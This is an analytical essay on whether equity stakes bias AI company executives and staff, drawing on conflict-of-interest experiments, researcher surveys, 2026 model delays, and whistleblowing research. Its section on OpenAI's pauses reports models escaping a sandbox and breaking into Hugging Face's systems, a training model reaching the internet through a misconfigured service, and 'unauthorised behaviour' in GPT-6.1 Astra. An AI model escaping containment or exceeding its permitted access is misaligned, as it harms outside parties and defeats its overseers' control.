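The most common response to a conflict of interest is to make people disclose it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can leave people who receive advice worse off. They had 147 students estimate the value of coins in jars. Some acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others, the estimators, saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimate was too high.

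The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the detailed results.

| Adviser's situation | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his coauthors suggest that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or may have raised their advice because they expected listeners to discount it. Listeners did discount it, but by too little. They subtracted about $4 more than listeners whose advisers were paid for accuracy, but the advice they received was nearly $8 higher. They were less accurate than people who hadn't been told about the conflict, and earned less.

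The advisers mostly seem to have known that their advice was biased. Those with a conflict of interest gave slightly higher private estimates, so they may have partly persuaded themselves, but the difference could easily be chance. As in the company-sale experiment, pay had no statistically clear effect on private beliefs. It mainly affected what advisers told other people, so this is a case of advisers hiding what they believed.

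Other researchers have found that disclosure works better when listeners get feedback or can punish bad advice, or when advisers have a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems fair. Reputation doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report that compulsory disclosure could still make it worse in a coin-jar experiment where advisers had reputations to protect.

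AI risk is much closer to the conditions in which disclosure fails. Nobody can check an estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a wrong estimate could be honest. It is already public knowledge that Anthropic's staff own a great deal of stock, but readers still can't tell whether to treat a 2% estimate as 3% or as 20%. Disclosure does let a board or regulator see who has a conflict of interest and give the decision to someone else, which helps even if readers don't know how to adjust for the bias.

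### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% in both industry and academia. If working for a company made people play down the danger of AI, the industry estimate should be lower. But industry includes people who build shopping recommendations or work for companies with little to lose from an AI slowdown, so the industry median might not reflect a difference among the few thousand people with large stakes in leading AI companies.

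A smaller survey gives weak evidence the other way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The gap between industry and academia is small, and fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. Industry staff were also less likely than academics to think that safety work wastes time, which is hard to explain by simple self-interest.

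Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Nearly two-thirds of the whole group knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The link between unfamiliarity and lack of worry can be explained without a financial stake. The least worried experts may not have come across the arguments, or they may not have looked into them because they thought the danger was remote.

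Where people work may affect whom they trust. *AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that many of the AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center (2025) doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly, and that those at universities doubted it most. University experts may judge the companies more clearly because they don't depend on them, or they may know less about what happens inside them.

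None of these surveys isolates the effect of equity. They group people by workplace, which also affects what people know, whom they talk to and what their colleagues expect them to think.

### Do optimists join AI companies?

Even a clear difference in risk estimates between AI company staff and university researchers wouldn't prove that the job had changed anyone's mind. If half of all AI researchers think the chance of catastrophe is 2% and half think it is 20%, the average is 11%. But if the optimists are four times as likely to take a job at an AI company, the average among company staff will be 5.6%, even though nobody has changed their view.

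Selection on this scale is plausible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI risk. Before the discussion, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event. People choose employers far more carefully than evening events, so selection among AI company staff could be at least as strong.

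Selection can also bring pessimists into AI companies. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may join one to work on safety, or because they would rather have careful people in charge of the most capable models. Anthropic in particular has recruited on this basis. Its staff could therefore be more worried than academics on average, even if owning shares has made them less worried.

If equity changes beliefs, paying evaluators in cash instead should make their estimates more accurate. But if optimists are more likely to apply, switching to cash wouldn't change the views of the people already there, and the company would do better to hire some evaluators who disagree with them.

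Some of the people with the largest stakes say the danger is high. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25%, and Elon Musk has given figures of 10% to 20%. Large stakes don't make everyone believe that AI is safe, or stop them from saying in public that it is dangerous.

But a stake might bias what people believe about their own company. A person can think that AI in general is very dangerous but that their company's next model is not, or that a rival would do worse if their company held back. The belief about rivals is especially convenient, since in the earlier example a small chance of a rival's disaster made a release acceptable at about 11 times the risk. It is also very hard to check, and the lawsuit experiments suggest that people read ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Amodei's 25% could therefore reflect an unbiased view of the danger, and be held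 alongside either a biased view of Anthropic's part in it or a clear view of both and a decision to go ahead anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with surveys that ask only about the overall chance of catastrophe.

### A study that could isolate equity

The experiments described above rule out selection because they assigned people to a side at random, but the sums were a few dollars. The mortgage and drug studies involve much more money but can't rule it out. A good study of AI companies would need large stakes that vary among staff for reasons unrelated to what they believe.

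Sudden jumps in private companies' valuations offer one possible way to test this. If a company tripled its valuation in October, an engineer who got a $1 million grant in September would have about three times as many shares as one who got the same grant in November. The two might have the same job and have arrived with similar opinions, but the first would now have far more at stake.

Researchers could ask staff with more equity and staff with less for private forecasts, and pay them for accuracy. The questions would need clear answers within a few months, such as whether outside testers would find a serious fault in the next model. They should also cover rivals' models, to show whether people with more equity are unduly confident about their own company. Asking everyone the same questions before they started work would show how much of any difference between the groups already existed.

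The researchers could then compare evaluators' private forecasts with their official reports and release recommendations. If evaluators with more equity privately forecast fewer faults and are less accurate, the stake has probably changed their beliefs. If their forecasts match everyone else's but their reports are milder, they are hiding some of what they believe. If their forecasts and reports both match everyone else's but they still recommend release more often, they are accepting a risk they see.

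A company would have to open its pay records and internal reports to outsiders, and there may be too few evaluators for a clear result. The forecasts would also cover only ordinary faults, while a stake can probably influence beliefs about catastrophes the most. Researchers can't reward accurate forecasts of the worst catastrophes because nobody would survive to collect the reward.

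## Have AI executives with large stakes held back risky releases?

Executives with very large stakes in AI companies held back models several times in 2026. Most of the delays lasted between 11 days and about two months, and the companies usually had a business reason to wait as well as a safety reason. A large stake evidently doesn't stop an executive from being cautious when a delay costs the company fairly little. No executive is known to have faced a choice between releasing a dangerous model and losing most of their fortune.

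| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Likely cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general access to Claude Mythos | Skill at breaking into software | About two months of general sales | Similar model released with safeguards on June 9 |
| July to August | OpenAI: training of its newest models | Weak security and monitoring | Slower research, extra computing | Largest training run restarted on August 28 |
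| September | OpenAI: training of its strongest models | A model got round network controls | 11 days of training | Training resumed on October 1 |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Seven weeks without a new flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 |
| September | OpenAI: stock market listing | Safety work to do first | Little so far | Listing expected in 2027 |
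| November | Anthropic: next model's training and new frontier releases | Time for security and alignment | At least six weeks of its lead | Training due to start in January |

### Claude Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos only to selected partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards against the most dangerous cyber, biological and chemical uses. NPR reports that Mythos is still restricted.

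This is a fairly good test of restraint, because the danger was mostly to outsiders and would not have interrupted sales.

The cost of the restriction is hard to estimate. Anthropic lost about two months of general sales of its best model, but kept selling its older ones. The restriction doesn't seem to have put investors off. Anthropic filed privately for a stock market listing before Fable 5 came out, at a reported valuation approaching $1 trillion, according to an analysis from Fudan University. As Stavros Gadinis pointed out, Anthropic thought it was ahead of its competitors, so it had less reason to fear that customers would leave.

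### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns points for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone required extra computing equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

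Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. But its published policy committed it to pause if a model reached a "Critical" level of cyber risk, and it had preliminary evidence that the unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. Continuing would have broken a public commitment. The large run restarted on August 28, according to a later OpenAI account, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was on the market within days.

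On September 20, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* adds that the models had no internet access when training resumed.

OpenAI announced on September 28 that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted the model to communicate better with users about the work it had done.

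Paying customers would notice those faults, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them before selling the model. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cites the training pauses and the postponed model as examples of taking more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI also now requires a "safety case", with stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and acknowledges that this slows releases. The document is the company's own account of its safety measures, published on November 18, the day after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

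OpenAI hasn't said how much the postponed release cost, but the effect on its president, Greg Brockman, who owns about 3.5% of the company, can be roughly estimated. If GPT-6.1 had added 5% to revenue of $50 billion a year, it would have brought in about $340 million over the 50 days before its replacement arrived. Brockman's share would be $12 million, or 0.04% of a stake worth nearly $30 billion.

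If the delay had instead permanently cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue, and investors still valued the company at 25 times its revenue, the company would have lost about $62 billion in value and Brockman about $2.2 billion. A brief delay is therefore weak evidence of what he would do if waiting meant losing customers permanently.

### Anthropic's pause after its listing

In August, when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by November 30, Dario Amodei had announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and would start pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no safety incident had prompted the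 training delay, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But the AI commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

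The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market listing. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from private investors, so it had little immediate need to please potential investors. Making the same announcement a month earlier would have been a harder test for its executives, because it could have lowered the offer price or put the listing in doubt, and some of them held equity that would vest only if the listing went ahead.

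The founders still had a lot to lose, because they couldn't sell most of their shares for months and couldn't have known that the price would rise on the day of the announcement. The pause hasn't ended, and extending it past January would be better evidence of restraint than starting it.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

In an interview published on September 12, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said that OpenAI had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could work together, and that it had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously good for shareholders. He was happy to do this work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety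 concerns, Sam Altman says*).

But in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027. Technology shares were volatile, and SpaceX's had done badly after its record listing. Altman also wanted a $1 trillion valuation, which was apparently the main reason for the delay, according to The Decoder. Techzine reports that when advisers offered the option of listing sooner at a lower valuation, he called it a "non-starter".

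OpenAI could also afford to wait to go public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027 and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). Altman may also have had a personal reason to wait, since he had said he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*, 2026).

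Developments Today's *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts* describes a message from before September in which Altman gave caution about self-improving AI as a reason to stay private. Market conditions had already made staying private attractive, and safety concerns may have strengthened the decision.

The postponement hasn't visibly cost OpenAI's owners much. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13% in a day on the June news. But OpenAI was later raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than Altman had wanted from the listing, and employees could sell shares without a listing. Altman himself has no direct stake. The decision delayed a share sale rather than a model release, though it kept OpenAI free for longer from the quarterly profit forecasts that Caskey and Ozel linked to workplace injuries.

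### Brockman's and Murati's testimony

A lawsuit brought by Elon Musk produced rare testimony about what OpenAI's leaders wanted. Musk, who had funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit, accused Altman and Brockman of putting making money ahead of its founding mission. In May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

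The court also heard about a line in Brockman's private journal on how he might reach $1 billion. Brockman replied that pay was secondary to the mission. The jury rejected Musk's suit.

Brockman's journal is better evidence than most of what executives say about money, because he wasn't writing for the public. It shows that he had thought about becoming very rich, and his stake is now worth about 30 times the sum he mentioned. But someone can want $1 billion and still care more about the mission, and we can't tell from the journal line which he would put first if they conflicted. We can't tell from the verdict either, because the jury was deciding Musk's legal claims, not whether Brockman's stake affected any release.

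It also matters little that Brockman invested nothing, because he would still lose $30 billion if OpenAI collapsed. He might find the loss easier to bear than someone who had invested their savings, but the testimony contains no evidence either way.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

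If Murati is right, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, misled a senior colleague about a safety check. She testified under oath, though she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But her testimony doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that money was Altman's motive. His lack of a direct stake makes personal wealth a less likely explanation than competition, impatience or a belief that the review was unnecessary. Taking equity away from executives wouldn't remove any of those other causes.

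The review process also depends on the executives it is supposed to restrain. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but company leaders can reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. With GPT-6.1, the researchers' concerns prevailed. Outsiders rarely hear when leaders overrule such concerns, so the public record probably makes executives look more cautious than they are.

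### Signs of commercial pressure

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and found no clear bottleneck that would slow it, NPR reports.

At that speed, a six-week delay doesn't slow Anthropic to its old pace. Even if the delay stopped all progress, the other 20 weeks of a half-year would bring as much progress as 40 weeks did before. METR's finding doesn't show the motive for this pace, however, because founders would move fast whether they wanted to get richer or thought a careful company had to stay in front.

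Some staff at both companies told Axios that they feared executives would put profits before safety, according to Daily Sabah. The report drew on more than two dozen people but doesn't establish how many shared this fear, and fear about future decisions isn't evidence that executives have already put profits first. Anthropic replied that it might slow or hold back releases even when doing so was costly, and six days later Amodei announced the pause.

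California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegations concern the company as a whole, and any kind of commercial pressure could have caused the alleged problems, including pressure that would exist if everyone were paid in cash.

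### Other reasons to wait

Caution can help a company sell its products and recruit staff. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies often then become more interested in the practice, and that he sees similar effects with customers. If he is right, some caution pays for itself, so an executive with a large stake has a financial reason to support it.

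Warnings about AI can also serve a company's interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks that many in the industry are sincere about safety, but notes that American companies face cheaper competitors. Many of these competitors offer open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. A September estimate put these models just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

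Rules that slowed every company could protect the leading companies' position. That incentive explains a call for legislation much better than a company's decision to delay its own model. If Anthropic alone slowed down for six weeks, it would lose about a third of a four-month lead.

Companies sometimes hold back a release because a government asks them to. OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer at the US government's request, so the restriction is weak evidence of what its executives, with their own money at stake, would have done without the request.

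Competition may matter more than personal wealth. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. Altman and Brockman now argue for shared standards, so that more cautious companies don't lose out. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they say that their own pause hurt them competitively and that they didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards.

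A delayed model puts a much smaller part of Alphabet's share price at risk than of Anthropic's, so Google's leaders should find it easiest to wait if personal wealth is the main influence on release decisions. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. This is weak evidence against wealth being the main influence, because Google may have had fewer safety problems to fix.

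The effects of wealth and competition are also hard to separate. A company that delays a release can lose customers to a competitor, and an executive with a large stake then loses money too. An executive without shares would still feel pressure from competitors, as Altman presumably does.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. Participants played in pairs, each choosing safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

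The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum, and one who did so half the time faced half that risk. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a 90% maximum chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%.

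The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of a player's choice was what the other player had just done. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it too were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step behind raised the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 57%. This increase was narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The pattern seems to have reversed among players who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to take another risk. The researchers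 hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

Every pair was competing, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without a competitor. It also didn't compare players with large and small fortunes at stake, or include any harm to outsiders. But it suggests that people can respond more to a competitor's latest move than to the size of their own risk. If AI executives behave the same way, new releases from Google or OpenAI could influence Anthropic's decision in January more than its founders' $20 billion stakes do.

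## Does equity keep AI employees from objecting or leaving?

Executives decide on releases, but they depend on staff who can object, refuse to work on a model or resign. Equity gives those staff a reason to keep quiet, and research on corporate fraud suggests that this incentive may have some effect. Even so, a few AI employees have given up money to leave, and others have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Equity may have more influence on how people object than on whether they do, since some of the harshest recent criticism of company leaders came from staff who would not give their names.

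Speaking out can cost an employee money in two ways. They forfeit their unvested equity if they lose their job or resign, and the rest of their equity is worth less if their criticism lowers the share price. At Anthropic, losing unvested equity is usually the bigger worry. About 39% of the paper gains on the company's options were unvested in September 2026. An employee with $10 million of gains, 39% of them unvested, would lose $3.9 million by leaving. If their criticism then lowered the share price by 1%, they would lose only about $61,000 more.

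### Options at companies with false accounts

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, investigated whether companies use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. They studied 663 American companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over false accounts between 1996 and 2011. They compared these with companies in a database of executive pay that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016).

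The companies accused of misreporting gave ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. They also granted more options than they did in years without misreporting. Fortune (2017) reports that companies issued 14% more options while they were allegedly misreporting.

Among the accused companies, those with an employee whistleblower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at those without one. Call and colleagues conclude that options discourage staff from reporting fraud. False accounts usually raise the share price, so employees with options gain until the fraud is discovered.

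Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016) calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asks for research to rule out other explanations. For example, companies may prefer to pay staff in options when staff are too optimistic about the share price. Optimistic staff would also be slower to suspect fraud, so companies that grant more options could have fewer whistleblowers even if none were trying to buy silence. Options are also an unreliable bribe, because they may become worthless if even one colleague reports the fraud.

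Other research suggests that options affect how ordinary staff behave. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies which gave staff more options did more to manage their reported profits. They did this by changing how they ran the business, for example by delaying spending, rather than through accounting entries. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. Like the whistleblowing study's finding, this is a correlation.

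*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* (Scheetz, Wall and Wilson) reports more complicated results from an experiment in which 211 people said whether they would report a fraud. The scenarios varied whether the stock options would vest soon or much later, and whether they were valuable or worthless at the current share price.

When vesting was near, people were more willing to report a fraud if their options were valuable, whereas when vesting was far off, they were more willing if the options were worthless. The first result is the opposite of what we would expect if options simply discouraged reporting. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. About half of the participants who held options said they would sell their shares on discovering a fraud if they could, which suggests another possible, less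 flattering explanation. Selling would be illegal, but it would let them report the fraud without losing money. The paper is a working draft under substantial revision, and it measures what people say they would do.

These findings may not apply to a dangerous AI model. A long-term shareholder has some reason to expose a fraud early, because the shares will probably fall further if the fraud grows. But a model that harms outsiders might keep earning money for years, in which case a shareholder would gain nothing by exposing it.

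### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to find the person or organisation that first exposed it.

In 152 corporate fraud cases, someone other than the company's management or board revealed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the stock market regulator 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their official jobs. Shareholders exposed only 3%. Employees had the advantage of seeing the evidence during their normal work.

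Among the employee whistleblowers in the study who gave their names, 82% said that they lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identities. These figures probably understate the danger, because people who expected the worst treatment would have stayed silent and so been left out of the study.

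More employees seem to have come forward because they could be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are more often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, but only 14% of those in other industries. In three cases that had already settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

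Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap. Employees in other regulated industries were not more likely to expose fraud, and the number of management layers in a company did not explain the difference. Healthcare also had a smaller share of weak lawsuits, so the rewards don't seem to have produced many false claims. But the comparison rests on one industry, which may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure.

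The study also tested whether stock options made employees more likely to expose fraud. It grouped staff at companies where the average employee held more than $6,699 of options with shareholders, analysts and auditors, as people with a financial reason to look for fraud. That combined group was still no more likely to expose it. Options didn't noticeably encourage employees to come forward, though the test doesn't show that they silenced anyone.

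AI employees have far more at stake. In the two days around a fraud's exposure, the company's shares fell by an average of 20%. A fall of that size would cost someone with $6,699 of shares about $1,300 and someone with $10 million of shares $2 million.

### The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within days.

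OpenAI's staff had been waiting to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure could have made their equity nearly worthless. They therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back, but they could also have wanted this because they trusted him, feared for their work or thought the board had acted unfairly. The board never explained its decision in detail. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he never got a clear account either.

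Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time, helped remove Altman after spending about a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. He then signed the petition for Altman's return. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he explained why: "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*, 2026).

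Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, similarly testified that he had sometimes deceived her and others. She said she still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'* reports that Nadella was very worried that employees would leave in large numbers.

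Fear of a collapse is consistent with almost any motive. An employee with $5 million of equity would want to prevent one, and so would an employee with no equity who believed in the company's mission. The threat to quit doesn't establish the staff's motive either. They would normally have lost their unvested equity by leaving, so the threat suggests they cared about more than money. But Microsoft had moved to hire Altman, so staff may have expected Microsoft to hire them too, or expected the board to give in before anyone had to leave.

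Comparing signers with non-signers would be more informative. If staff due to sell in the tender offer signed sooner than teammates who had nothing to sell, money probably mattered. No published study has made that comparison.

Sutskever's stake didn't stop him from voting to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. He kept the stake when he left the company in 2024, and it was worth roughly $7 billion by the time of the trial.

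The revolt also showed that employees with equity can actively oppose their board. Their shared financial interests made it easier to act together against a board that had no duty to protect their shares. A board that stopped an important release could face similar resistance, especially if it gave as little explanation. Staff might respond differently if the board published test results showing that the model was dangerous.

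### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away vested equity from former employees who would not promise to stop criticising the company. People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity.

Many OpenAI employees received profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits. They could sell these units only in tender offers that OpenAI organised. The documents they signed on joining said they would lose their units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Employees could easily have taken this for a routine promise not to sue.

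The document they received on leaving went much further, barring them for life from criticising OpenAI or revealing that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that they had seven days to accept in two cases that Vox reviewed. When one former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, the company told him it could stop him from selling his equity, which could have made it almost worthless to him even if he still owned it.

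Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left in 2024. He later said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he expected to lose so much, his refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said about the company, though it can't show that he was right.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the clause a mistake and said he hadn't known about it. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked to Vox carried the signatures of Altman, strategy chief Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel on some of the provisions. Altman may have signed without reading closely, but the documents make his denial harder to accept.

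OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce their promises not to criticise the company. NBC Los Angeles reports one exception: agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had been ready to give up.

Vox found that most former employees gave in to OpenAI's threat to cancel their equity and signed agreements not to criticise the company, which didn't need to cancel any. Some may never have planned to criticise OpenAI, so we can't tell from their signatures how much criticism the public missed. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that an AI company has used equity to discourage dissent.

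The threat did not silence everyone. Six days before OpenAI withdrew the terms, Jan Leike, who had led its team on long-term AI risks, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A listed company has less power of this kind. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, former employees can sell vested shares on the stock exchange without an invitation from the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

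Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of gambling with people's lives.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He said staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, so he gave up all of his. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he said the financial cost had barely affected his decision.

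He still owned equity in OpenAI, though he hasn't said how much. That equity may have made the loss easier to bear. It also means he wasn't entirely disinterested, since OpenAI could gain from damage to Anthropic. But he attacked both companies, so he probably wasn't trying to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its safety rules. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He also claimed that neither company was acting responsibly, but his main objection was to the race itself. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such powerful systems.

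He blamed the race on beliefs more than on greed. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, paying Anthropic's staff in cash instead of equity would not remove their main reason for continuing.

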